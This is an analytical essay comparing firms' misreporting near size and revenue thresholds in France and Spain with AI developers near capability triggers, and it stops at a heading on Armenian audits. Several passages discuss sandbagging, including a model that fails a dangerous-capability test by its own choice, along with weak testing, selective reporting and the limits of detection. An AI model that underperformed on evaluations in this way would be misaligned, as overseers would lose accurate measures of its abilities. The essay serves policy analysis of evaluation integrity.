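# Real responses and misreporting near thresholds: from firm size rules to AI capability evaluations

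## Size thresholds and AI capability triggers

French companies with 50 or more employees have extra legal duties, such as setting up a works council and sharing profits with staff. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues found in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022) that far more companies declare 49 employees than 50 on their tax returns.

The line at 50 is a threshold, which economists also call a notch, where a duty or cost begins all at once. The pile of companies at 49 is bunching, an unusual cluster on the favourable side of a threshold. A company can join that cluster through a real response, by actually stopping at 49 people, or through misreporting, by employing 55 and declaring 49. The two look identical on a tax return, so telling them apart takes an independent record, a second measure of the same quantity that was made for another purpose and that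 the company cannot easily alter. Askenazy and colleagues used administrative data on all employees as their independent record, and the spike at 49 disappeared in those data.

Whether companies change their behavior or only misreport it affects how one judges a threshold rule. If French companies really stay at 49 employees, the law reduces employment and growth. If they only report 49, they still grow, but their staff go without the works council. A rule that halts AI development at some dangerous level of ability is meant to make developers stop, so it fails if they only appear to have stopped.

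AI companies and legislators have begun to write threshold rules based on AI ability rather than headcount. A capability trigger is a stated level of AI ability at which a duty begins, such as adding safeguards or halting training. If a model seems to be just below a trigger, its developer may have stopped increasing its ability there. The developer may also have tested the model too weakly, hidden what it can do, or chosen which results to show.

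### From a test score to a decision

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. Evaluators score the model on tasks that stand in for the ability they worry about, such as solving laboratory problems that a weapons-maker would face or breaking into a computer network. The score depends heavily on elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing time or extra training. A model that fails a task at first may succeed with better tools or more tries. A high score is therefore fairly good evidence that the model has the ability, but a low score is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

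*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and the AI company Anthropic, notes that developers widely use evaluations of dangerous abilities to trigger "conditional safety plans". A score triggers a plan less directly than that phrase suggests, and less directly than a firm's size triggers rules under French law, which sets a specific number. In October 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, stopped fixing its tests in advance because predefined tests might miss new risks or raise the alarm too early. Its staff instead had to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

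Anthropic's current rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risk. Company experts assess the risks and draft a report, colleagues look for its weak points, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination. The board learns of the decision afterwards. It must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models already pose similar risks. A score is one of several pieces of evidence, and the people who weigh it work for the company that the trigger would bind. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling out the threshold was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

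One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that speeds up AI research, does include numbers. The company will treat it as met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It will also treat it as met if AI progress doubles its earlier rate, for reasons that plausibly have much to do with automation, and the trend looks likely to bring still faster progress. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so if a normal year multiplies the effective resources behind a model by 9, a doubled year multiplies them by about 81. The rate must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.

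In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the private version of that report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models of July 15 had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not. On November 10 Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

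Treating 1.97 against a threshold of 2 as the AI version of 49 employees against a threshold of 50 would be a mistake, or at least premature. Headcount is a count, whereas 1.97 is an estimate that depends on the choice of baseline and benchmarks, and its error surely exceeds 0.03. A single result near the threshold also doesn't show that results cluster there.

### Triggers for safeguards and triggers for a halt

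Most capability triggers in force today call for safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the frameworks published by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, in which reaching a stated ability sets off stronger security and tighter controls on use. On December 2, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its framework, in effect since July 8, 2026, as current. A typical trigger in it is an AI system that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. Training continues, but Anthropic undertakes to maintain protections at least as strong as those it already has. These include automatic filters on user requests and model answers, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways round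 the filters, and security controls.

A safeguard trigger can still lead to a halt if the safeguards are not ready in time. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that general commitment in its February 2026 rewrite, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now commits to delay as needed in two cases, both of which require that it has, or is about to have, a model past the automated-research threshold. The first is that it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is that it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained,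 and its own protections fall short of theirs. The company says it may also pause in other circumstances, but it does not commit to doing so.

Triggers that would halt training outright are so far only proposals. The most prominent is a US bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities equal to or above human ones across a broad range of tasks, or a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Separately, it would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and a review process running. Companies that try to get round the prohibitions would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, and individuals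 would face up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

The words "can easily be modified to exhibit" extend the ban to what a model could do after a little more work, so a low score on a test that made little effort to draw out its abilities would be no defence. But the sponsors' summary doesn't specify a test, a score, or how much work counts as easy. Del Schlangen objects in Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits that the bill would ban. If that is right, developers would start out above the trigger, and the question of who is hiding capabilities to stay just below it would hardly arise.

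Other proposals would slow AI development without stopping it at a set level of ability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for legal speed limits on AI that improves AI. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model, one of the most capable, to help build its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

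Regulators have often used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, instead of measuring its capabilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations poses systemic risk. Compute is much more like a firm's headcount than capability is, because a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is only a proxy for capability, since better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that limits training compute, with monitoring from 10<sup>22</sup> operations, about a week of computation on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. It states a preference for limiting training by the capabilities of the trained system. As a partial remedy, inspectors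 would evaluate models from the monitored range and adjust the limits as methods improve.

### Ways of ending up below a trigger

A developer near a capability trigger has more options than a French company with 49 employees. The table compares these options with what the company might do in a similar position.

| Response | What the developer does | What it alters | Counterpart in a French company |
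|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halts training before the model reaches the stated ability | Capability | Hires nobody after the 49th employee |
| Change what is built | Trains a narrower model, or leaves dangerous material out of its training | Capability | Buys a machine in place of a 50th employee |
| Test weakly | Gives the model poor prompts, few tools or little computing time | Measurement only | Counts its staff carelessly |
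| Underperform on purpose | Arranges for the model to fail the test, or has a model that fails it by its own choice | Measurement only | Employs 55 people and declares 49 |
| Choose what to report | Discloses the models, tests, runs or dates that look compliant | Measurement only | Declares the headcount of its quietest month |
| Move the threshold | Rewrites the definition of the trigger | Neither; the rule changes | Lobbies for a threshold of 100 |

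Some of these practices have names. Underelicitation is testing a model without trying hard enough to draw out its abilities, so that the score understates them. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, whether the developer arranges it or the model produces it. Selective reporting is choosing what to disclose so that the result looks compliant.

Real events do not always fit neatly into one row. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). This pause fits the first row poorly, because keeping a model inside the company does not make it less able. The company also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which Parekh also describes. That delay fits the row better, because pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires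 most of its ability.

Developers can also lower a model's measured capability by accident while leaving its real capability intact. They sometimes try to remove a dangerous skill from a finished model by further training, a technique known as unlearning. Taylor and colleagues point out that shallow unlearning may leave the skill in place and only teach the model to underperform. The developer would then have a sandbagging model while believing that the skill was gone.

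Weak testing can also be unintentional. In a 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It judged it unlikely that the tests had substantially understated what the model could do.

A developer can move a threshold only if it wrote the threshold itself. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, the board approves them, and the company publishes a log. The July 2026 log records a revision of the automated-research threshold. Under the revision, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools make progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but other factors slow it enough to keep the overall rate steady. Anthropic's stated reason was that the threshold should capture the start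 of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady rate is no sign of it. The timing could raise suspicion, because the revision took effect one week before the date at which METR thought a crossing plausible. But four months later Anthropic declared the revised threshold met, which would be unexpected if it had made the change to avoid crossing the threshold.

### Where the comparison with firms breaks down

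Askenazy and colleagues stress that the legal headcount is hard to calculate, but an employer with 55 people on the payroll can count them on any given day. If it declares 49, it has been either dishonest or careless with figures it already had. A developer learns what its model can do only by testing it, and whatever test it uses, a better one might have found more. A developer can therefore be honest and careful and still report that its model is below the trigger when it is above.

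The same gap causes trouble with timing. A company knows when it has 49 employees and can decide not to hire another, but a model has to exist, at least in part, before anyone can test it. A rule against reaching some ability therefore depends on tests during training or on forecasts. Anthropic allowed for this when it wrote that its threshold is met if it will "observe or expect" a doubling. However, Zinner notes that Anthropic has not published enough of the forecasting evidence behind the November determination for outsiders to assess it.

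Thousands of French companies have close to 50 employees and face the same threshold, so economists can plot the distribution of firm sizes and see the spike just below it. Only a handful of developers train frontier models, each releases a few a year, and each has written its own thresholds in its own words, so there is no distribution in which a spike could appear. Finding out why a particular model sits below a particular trigger requires examining that model and its developer, including the training records, the tests, how hard the testers tried, and any unpublished results.

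## Choosing between staying below and reporting below

A firm that wants to appear below a threshold can produce less, or it can conceal its true size, which takes resources and carries risk. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, modelled this choice for firms in Spain, where a special unit of the tax authority monitors companies that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. Tax rates are the same on both sides of that line, but auditors scrutinize firms above it much more closely. The unit fully audited about 10% of its firms each year, compared with barely 1% of smaller firms, according to an earlier version of the paper, *The Efficiency Costs of Tax Enforcement* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2012).

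### Output and hidden revenue

In the 2015 model a firm decides how much to produce and how much revenue to hide. It picks both to maximize its expected profit after tax:

(1 − t)(R − wx) − qz − κ(u) + tu[1 − (1 + θ)p]

Here R = ψf(x, z) is the firm's true revenue, since output sells at a price of 1, and p = φh(u) is the chance of detection.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| t | Tax rate on profits |
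| ψ | The firm's productivity, which it cannot choose |
| x and w | Inputs that the firm can deduct from its taxable profit, and their unit price |
| z and q | Inputs that it cannot deduct, and their unit price |
| f(x, z) | What those inputs yield, before productivity scales it up or down |
| u | Revenue that the firm hides |
| κ(u) | The cost of hiding it, such as keeping a second set of books or turning away customers who pay by card |
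| φ | Monitoring effort, meaning the number and skill of the auditors |
| h(u) | How strongly the hidden amount shows up in records that auditors can check |
| θ | The fine, as a share of the evaded tax |

The first two terms give the profit of an honest firm. The last term is the expected gain from cheating. Hiding u saves tu in tax, but the authority finds out with probability p, and the firm must then pay the tax plus a fine. With a tax rate of 30%, a firm that hides €100,000 saves €30,000. If the chance of detection is 10% and the fine equals the evaded tax, the expected gain falls to €24,000, before the cost of concealment.

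To find the best u, suppose that the firm hides one more euro. It saves the tax on that euro, less the repayment and fine it can expect. Against this, concealment becomes a little more expensive, and detection becomes more likely for all the revenue it was already hiding. The firm stops where the gain from the last euro equals the cost:

t[1 − φh(u)(1 + θ)] = κ′(u) + tu(1 + θ)φh′(u)

The prime marks the rate at which a quantity rises with u. A higher φ lowers the left side and raises the right, so the two sides are equal only at a smaller u. For example, with a tax rate of 0.3, a fine equal to the evaded tax, h(u) = u and κ(u) = 0.15u², the condition reduces to u = 1/(1 + 4φ). Tripling φ from 0.25 to 0.75 then cuts hidden revenue from 0.5 to 0.25.

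Two other conditions determine production. The firm buys deductible inputs until one more unit adds w to revenue, and non-deductible inputs until one more unit adds q/(1 − t). Neither condition contains φ or u, so more auditors make the firm declare more without changing how much it produces.

That result relies on the 2015 version's assumption that the chance of detection depends on the amount hidden. In the 2012 version, the chance also rises with the firm's size, because large firms are more visible. A firm that evades tax then holds back production to avoid attention, and stricter enforcement can affect output as well as reporting.

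Detection is also a product, φ times h(u), so it requires both auditors and records. If hidden revenue leaves no trace, h(u) stays close to zero, and hiring more auditors barely increases detection.

### When monitoring jumps at a threshold

Now suppose that firms reporting revenue of up to €6 million face one level of monitoring and firms reporting more face a higher one. Reported revenue is ψf(x, z) − u, so a firm whose best plan would put it slightly above €6 million can stay under by producing less or hiding more. Monitoring can now affect production, because a firm's output helps determine which level of monitoring it faces.

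Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez sort firms by productivity. The least productive would report less than €6 million anyway, so they change nothing. The most productive accept the closer monitoring, produce as before and hide less. Those in between report exactly €6 million. The most productive firm in this middle group is the "marginal buncher", for which staying under the threshold and crossing it are equally profitable.

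A buncher will usually do some of both. It had already chosen its best output and its best u, so a very small change in either costs it almost nothing. Both changes become more expensive as they grow, and in the cheapest mix the last euro cut from output costs as much as the last euro hidden. If cutting output quickly becomes expensive, the buncher will rely mostly on hiding. In the 2017 appendix to their article, Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez treat a pure cut in output and pure concealment as two extremes, mainly to work out how each would show up in a firm's accounts. Their Spanish data pointed mostly to concealment.

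### An invented example at 50 employees

Unlike the Spanish threshold, which brings closer inspection, the French threshold at 50 employees brings duties that cost money even if the firm is never inspected. Suppose these duties cost a firm 30, with all amounts in thousands of euros. A firm that would otherwise employ 49 + d people can shrink by d workers, which costs 2d². It can keep those workers and hide them, which costs d plus the probability of detection times a fine of 100. Or it can comply and pay the 30.

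| Employees | Cost of shrinking to 49 | Cost of hiding, 10% detection | Cost of hiding, 40% detection | Cost of complying | Choice at 10% | Choice at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 11 | 41 | 30 | Shrink | Shrink |
| 51 | 8 | 12 | 42 | 30 | Shrink | Shrink |
| 52 | 18 | 13 | 43 | 30 | Hide | Shrink |
| 53 | 32 | 14 | 44 | 30 | Hide | Comply |
| 68 | 722 | 29 | 59 | 30 | Hide | Comply |
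| 69 | 800 | 30 | 60 | 30 | Hide or comply | Comply |

When the chance of detection is 10%, firms with 50 or 51 employees shrink to 49, and firms with 52 to 68 keep their staff but report 49. If there is one firm of each size, and the firm with 69 employees complies, 19 extra firms report 49 employees, 17 of them falsely. When the chance of detection is 40%, misreporting always costs more than complying, so firms with 50 to 52 employees shrink and larger firms comply. Only three extra firms then report 49 employees, all truthfully.

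Stricter enforcement brings 16 firms into compliance, but it also leads the firm with 52 employees to dismiss three people it would otherwise have hidden. This doubles real job losses from three to six. A labor ministry would count the extra losses as a drawback of enforcement, but a real reduction of this kind would be the goal of a rule intended to make AI developers stop.

Although the two clusters differ in size, an economist can't tell from a graph of declared headcounts whether firms are shrinking or hiding without knowing the costs. If shrinking cost only 0.08d² instead of 2d², and detection stayed at 10%, every firm from 50 to 68 would prefer to shrink. The firm of 68 would do so only narrowly, since shrinking would cost it 28.88, hiding 29 and complying 30. The declared headcounts would be exactly the same as in the first case, with 19 extra firms at 49 and none between 50 and 68,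 but no firm would be lying.

Kanbur and Keen (2014), in *Thresholds, Informality, and Partitions of Compliance*, make the same point about people and firms that pay no tax. Some are too small to owe any. Others, called adjusters, could earn more but legally keep their income just under the threshold. A third group earns more than the threshold but declares income below it, or hides from the tax authority entirely. Tax receipts are zero in every case, but the effects on output and the remedies differ.

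One remedy is to move the threshold. According to an article published by the IMF (2015), raising the threshold for value-added tax turns some ghosts into adjusters, because they don't have to shrink as much to get below it honestly. The existing adjusters can also produce a little more. Similarly, in the invented example, if the duties begin at 52 employees instead of 50, the firms of 52 and 53 stop hiding and shrink by one or two people. But at 10% detection, the firms of 69 and 70 start to hide because they now have fewer people to conceal, so the number of firms hiding stays the same.

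### Halt triggers and safeguards triggers

An AI developer faces a similar choice, assuming for now that it knows exactly what its model can do. If crossing a threshold triggers a requirement for safeguards, the developer is in much the same position as the French firm. It can cross openly, pay for filters and security, and continue, so hiding the crossing saves it only the cost of the safeguards. If crossing triggers a halt, a developer that crosses openly has to stop, so hiding is worth the whole value of continued growth.

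The effect on deterrence is easy to work out. Let V be what a developer gains by hiding successfully, L what it loses if someone catches it, c the cost of concealment and p the chance of detection. On average hiding brings in (1 − p)V − pL − c, compared with honesty. Honesty is at least as good when

p ≥ (V − c)/(V + L)

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) sets up the same comparison for AI agents that submit reasons for their proposed actions to an auditor. Its inequality adds the extra cost of misreporting where it should subtract it. This looks like a slip, since a lie that is harder to prepare should be easier to deter.

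For illustration, suppose that continued growth is worth 1,000 to a developer, safeguards cost 30 and concealment costs 5.

| | Halt trigger (V = 1,000) | Safeguards trigger (V = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection needed if the penalty is 100 | 90% | 19% |
| Detection needed if the penalty is 1,000 | 50% | 2.4% |
| Penalty needed if detection is 20% | 3,975 | 95 |

The numbers are invented, but whenever continued growth is worth more than the safeguards cost, a halt trigger needs better detection or heavier penalties to deter misreporting than a trigger that only requires safeguards. Fines may also be insufficient, because a company cannot pay more than it has. If growth beyond the trigger is worth several times everything the company owns today, no fine will deter misreporting at a 20% chance of detection.

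A halt trigger also changes who has reason to lie. In the example with 50 employees, the large firms told the truth because hiding 20 or more people cost at least as much as the duties did. Under a halt, the loss from reporting truthfully grows with the value of whatever the developer could have built next, instead of staying fixed at 30. The developers with the best prospects beyond the trigger therefore have the most to gain from concealment.

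Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the old commitment to hold back models whose safeguards were not ready, so it could be either kind of trigger, depending on how hard the safeguards were to build. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gives an insider's account of how two levels of that commitment affected the company.

The lower level required better security and strong protection against people who try to trick a model into helping with chemical or biological weapons. These requirements were hard to meet but achievable, and Anthropic chose caution when it was unsure whether they were needed. It put the protections in place in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. It had no compelling evidence then that the risk was high, and it still had none more than nine months later, despite running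 a large randomized trial.

Staff generally understood the next level, however, to require protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, against theft by state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant abilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the defences ready by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be similar. The company's risk assessment then came under what he calls "distortive pressure". GovAI likewise reports that Anthropic had an incentive not to declare a higher threshold crossed, since doing so could have meant very costly measures or a pause.

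This comparison is useful because the company and the policy were the same, and mainly the consequences of crossing the threshold differed. But it covers only one company, and the account comes from its policy lead, who had pushed for about a year to change the policy and so had reason to stress its faults. The admission that risk assessments were under pressure also reflects badly on the company, which makes it somewhat more credible. Even so, the account describes pressure on judgements, which is less serious than concealing a result.

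Karnofsky concludes that such requirements work best when the target is "ambitious but achievable". Targets like that would make reporting more honest. But if a trigger only requires what a developer can manage while continuing development, it will never bring about a halt, even when only a halt would be safe.

An escape clause doesn't remove the temptation to misreport either. Anthropic's earlier policy let it relax its measures if competitors were not taking similar ones. GovAI argues that if Anthropic had kept the pause and relied on that clause, it would have had an incentive to claim that its model added little to the existing risk, whether or not this was true. Any misreporting would then have been about the model's marginal effect on risk instead of its ability.

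A commenter on Karnofsky's post raised a more basic objection, that a company has not really committed to pausing if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. In the model, rewriting the rule is another way to get below the threshold, and it is easy under a voluntary policy. No company would accept more trouble or risk to hide a capability than it would face by rewriting the trigger. A company can't rewrite a law itself, though it can lobby to change it, so the incentive to hide a capability under a statutory halt could be much stronger than anything Anthropic has experienced.

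### Where the analogy fails

Unlike the firm in the model, a developer may not know whether it is above the threshold, and it can decide how thoroughly to test. Suppose it believes there is a 40% chance that a thorough test would show a crossing. With the same invented values as before, the expected cost of that test is 400 under a halt trigger and 12 under a safeguards trigger. A developer that would never falsify a result could still have a strong reason to run a weak test. Deterrence is also weaker because the penalty L applies to lying, not to accurately reporting a weak test.

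Uncertainty can also have the opposite effect. A cautious developer that cannot tell how close its model is to the trigger would have to stop well short of it, so real restraint might leave no cluster just below the trigger. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" between these two cases, in which a company can show neither that the risk is low nor that it is high. Two honest people could report such a model differently, and the burden of crossing the trigger may well influence whose view prevails.

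In the tax model, the authority compares a firm's reported sales with its customers' reported purchases. No customer files a matching record of an AI model's abilities, so h(u) may stay low even if the regulator employs many inspectors. The developer's staff are perhaps the nearest substitute for customer records. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez cite the argument that large firms find evasion harder because any employee might expose it, and the same would apply to a developer whose researchers know what the model can do.

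A firm that hides a worker gets that worker's full output, but a developer can hardly advertise an ability that it denies having. It can still use the ability inside the company, so hiding should be most worthwhile for abilities that are valuable without being sold, most obviously speeding up AI research. If inspectors concentrated on the largest training runs, a developer that hides abilities might also show a little real restraint by keeping its runs smaller, much as firms in the 2012 model hold back production to avoid attention.

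The model treats each firm's choice as independent of the others', but the value to an AI developer of continuing depends heavily on what its rivals do. A developer loses less by stopping if its rivals stop too, because it keeps its relative position. If it suspects that they are secretly continuing, it expects to lose more by stopping and has more reason to continue secretly itself. Doubts about other developers' honesty could therefore undermine a halt that all of them would have preferred to keep.

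Finally, the firm's objective gives it no reason to stay under the line except to avoid the rule. A company with 55 employees has no reason to fear the six who put it over. A developer, however, might believe that an AI model beyond the trigger is dangerous to the developer as well as to others, and stop even if nobody were checking. In the economic model, this would count as a further cost of hiding, which could be large for some developers and close to zero for others.

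## How economists tell real from misreported responses

Declared sizes can cluster because firms really limit their size or because they lie about it, so economists look for other evidence that would differ between the two cases. They compare the declaration with an independent record, check whether the figures in a firm's accounts are consistent, use audit results, or measure how quickly declared figures change when a rule changes. The independent record is usually the clearest evidence, and France has a very good one.

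### Two counts of French employees

French employers give the state information about their staff in two ways. On its tax return, a firm enters a single number, the average of its headcounts at the end of each quarter. It also sends the social security system a record for each employee, with start and end dates, hours and pay, because pensions and benefits depend on these details. Payroll software generates the records, mistakes in them can lead to heavy fines, and inspectors look for workers the firm has left out.

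The spike at 49 disappears in these payroll records, but that could be because they count employees differently, not because firms misreport. The statistics office's usual payroll figures are in full-time equivalents, so two half-time employees count as one, whereas on the tax return they count as two. Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, therefore rebuilt the tax-return headcount from the individual payroll records, using the same quarterly dates and accounting year, and found that the spike still disappeared.

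They then compared the two numbers firm by firm for 2002 to 2015. Only 10 to 20% of firms had declared exactly what their payroll records implied. About half declared too few employees even at sizes of 30 or 40, where they had no threshold to avoid. Most of this looks like carelessness, and in two thirds of firms the gap was no more than two people. Around 50 employees, however, the share declaring too few rose from about 50% to 70%. Carelessness should not increase at exactly the size where declaring too few employees lets a firm avoid setting up a works council, so the 20-point rise is a better indication of deliberate misreporting than the full 70%.

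The amounts by which firms understate their size are even stronger evidence of deliberate misreporting. The share of firms that understate by exactly one employee jumps at a true size of 50, the share that understate by exactly two jumps at 51, and so on. In each case, the firm declares 49 employees. The jumps get smaller as the understatement grows, but they are still visible among firms that are more than 20 employees over the threshold.

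Askenazy and colleagues found a spike of firms with 50 employees in the payroll records that reported one fewer on their tax returns, but no matching spike of firms with 48 that reported one more. If the tax returns were right and the payroll records were full of errors, both spikes should appear, because some firms that truly have 49 employees would be recorded as having 50 and others as having 48.

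What a firm gains by this is less obvious, because the headcount on its tax return doesn't legally decide whether it needs a works council. The labour code uses full-time equivalents, measured month by month, with separate rules for apprentices, temporary workers and people covering for absent colleagues. But in practice, firms seem to follow the declared number. Among single-site firms, the share with a works council the following year jumps from about 25% to 60% when declared size reaches 50. There is no jump when payroll-based size reaches 50, and more than half of the firms with about 70 full-time equivalents had filed no report of a works council election.

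The likely reason is that unions and employees can look up the declared number in public company registers but, for most of the period, could not see the data behind the legal number. Without that data, they would not know when to ask for a works council. The legal number is hard even for courts to determine. In 2017 France's highest civil court settled a dispute about one firm's size in 2004 and 2005. For November 2004, the auditor appointed by the works council had counted 50.31 workers and the employer's auditor 49.98.

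### The estimate that French rules cost 3.4% of GDP

In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used declared firm sizes to estimate that the rules starting at 50 employees cost France 3.4% of GDP. Askenazy and colleagues convert this to €92 billion for 2019.

The estimate starts from a regularity in firm sizes called a power law: each time size doubles, the number of firms falls by a constant proportion. In the French figures, firms of a given size are a bit under 30% as common as firms half that size. Plotted on logarithmic scales, this relationship is a straight line. In the French tax data, the line breaks at 50 employees. There is an excess of firms just below 50, a dip up to about 58, and then a second straight line with a similar slope, but lower than the first.

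Garicano and colleagues attribute the break to the rules and estimate that a labour tax of about 2.3% of wages, applied only to firms with 50 or more employees, would produce the same pattern. If French wages could fall freely to absorb this cost, the loss would be 1.3% of GDP. They put the loss at 3.4% because they assume that wages fall only 70% as far as needed, which leaves some people unemployed.

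The estimate therefore depends more on the lower line above 50 than on the peak at 49. Misreporting affects both, because a firm with 55 employees that reports 49 adds one firm to the peak and removes one from the count above 50. But misreporting is unlikely to explain why the line is still lower at 300 employees, since few firms of that size could credibly report 49.

Garicano and colleagues had considered misreporting and thought it unlikely to matter much. Employers who lied risked fines and prison, and workers with contracts and pension rights are hard to hide. The state also had 2,190 inspectors in 2009, about one for every 100 firms with ten or more employees.

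Askenazy and colleagues have a good reply to this: the firms declared all their workers to social security, where inspectors look, and put a wrong headcount on a tax form that nobody checks. The headcount generally doesn't affect the tax due, so firms aren't fined for getting it wrong. The statistics office itself considered the number poor and, from 2008, replaced it with other sources wherever it could.

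The other defence, that social security data give similar results, is harder to assess. Garicano and colleagues report a fainter break in these data, which they attribute to the statistics office's method of calculating full-time equivalents, which omits almost a quarter of jobs. Askenazy and colleagues put the missing jobs back and still found no break around 50. The samples also differ, since the first team's main results are for manufacturing firms in 2000 and the second team's payroll data cover the whole private sector from 2002. Askenazy and colleagues conclude that the cost may be smaller than 3.4%, but they give no estimate of their own and say they are not claiming it is zero.

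Owners do seem to lose some profit when a firm's declared size passes 50. Profit per employee drops from about €6,400 to €5,300, or roughly €55,000 in total for a firm of that size. The working paper attributes about €40,000 of this to works councils and profit sharing, but the calculation seems to contain a misplaced decimal point. It puts a works council's budget, 0.2% of the wage bill, at €29,000 a year. With average pay of around €29,000, 0.2% of the wages of 50 people is only €2,900. After correction, the two duties explain about €30,000. Value added per worker is the same on both sides of the threshold, so at least part of the lost profit has probably gone to employees, which would be a transfer rather than a loss of GDP.

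### Spanish accounts that don't fit together

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez studied Spanish firms with revenue near €6 million, where closer tax monitoring begins. They had no second record of the firms' revenue, so they looked at reported spending on materials and wages as a share of reported revenue.

A firm that really cuts its output to stay under €6 million would otherwise have been bigger. In the model, it is also more productive than other firms just below the threshold, so it needs less material and labour for each euro of sales. Many such firms would lower the average ratios of materials and labour to sales among firms just below the threshold. A firm that only hides revenue raises both ratios, because it buys inputs for its full output but reports less revenue.

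Suppose a firm sells €6.3 million, spends 78% of that on materials and 11% on wages, and hides €300,000 of revenue. Its materials are now 81.9% of reported revenue and its wages 11.6%. But a firm that misreports revenue may misreport costs as well. Claiming for materials it never bought reduces its profit tax and value-added tax. Paying some wages in cash avoids payroll taxes, which came to 38% of pay. If this firm pays €93,000 of its wages in cash, its reported wages fall to 10% of reported revenue.

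| What firms just below €6 million are doing | Materials ratio on crossing the line | Wage ratio on crossing the line |
|---|---|---|
| Producing less | Rises | Rises |
| Hiding revenue only | Falls | Falls |
| Hiding revenue and falsifying costs | Falls | Rises |
| Actual Spanish data, 1995–2007 | Falls from almost 80% to 78% | Rises from 10% to 11% |

*Firms' Responses to Tax Enforcement Strategies* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2013), an earlier version of the study, used a different database and found different levels but changes in the same directions. Materials fell from about 66% of revenue below the threshold to 64.5% above it, and labour costs rose from 15% to 16%. Firms below the threshold had similar numbers of employees but lower average pay, which accounted for most of the gap in labour costs. One would expect this pattern if those firms paid some wages in cash.

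The wage ratio just below the line could also be low because of which firms are there. Labour-intensive firms might find cheating too risky, since many employees could witness it, and stay out of the cluster. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez reject this explanation because, across 16 sectors, the size of the cluster had no significant relationship with the number of employees in a typical firm. With only 16 sectors the test is fairly weak, but its results don't favour this explanation.

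A more serious problem is that the closer monitoring changes how firms above the line report, even those far from it. Taxable profit is steady at about 5% of revenue below €6 million and about 6% above it. The two ratios could therefore jump even if every firm in the cluster had really cut its output, because firms above the line overstate their costs less. The ratios are good evidence that misreporting changes at €6 million, but weaker evidence about which firms misreport. The 2013 version concludes that the response can't be entirely real, but that the data don't prove it is all evasion.

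Evasion is a more plausible explanation at the Spanish threshold, though, because firms above it are monitored more closely, and an honest firm has little reason to avoid that beyond some inconvenience. The average reduction in reported revenue is also larger in sectors where auditors can check more of a firm's sales against its customers' invoices. It is roughly €110,000 to €150,000 in sectors such as metal manufacturing, which sell mostly to other firms, and €60,000 to €70,000 among retailers, restaurants and hotels. Even a firm that really did produce less to stay under the threshold may have done so to keep auditors from finding something else it had misreported.

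### What auditors found in Armenia

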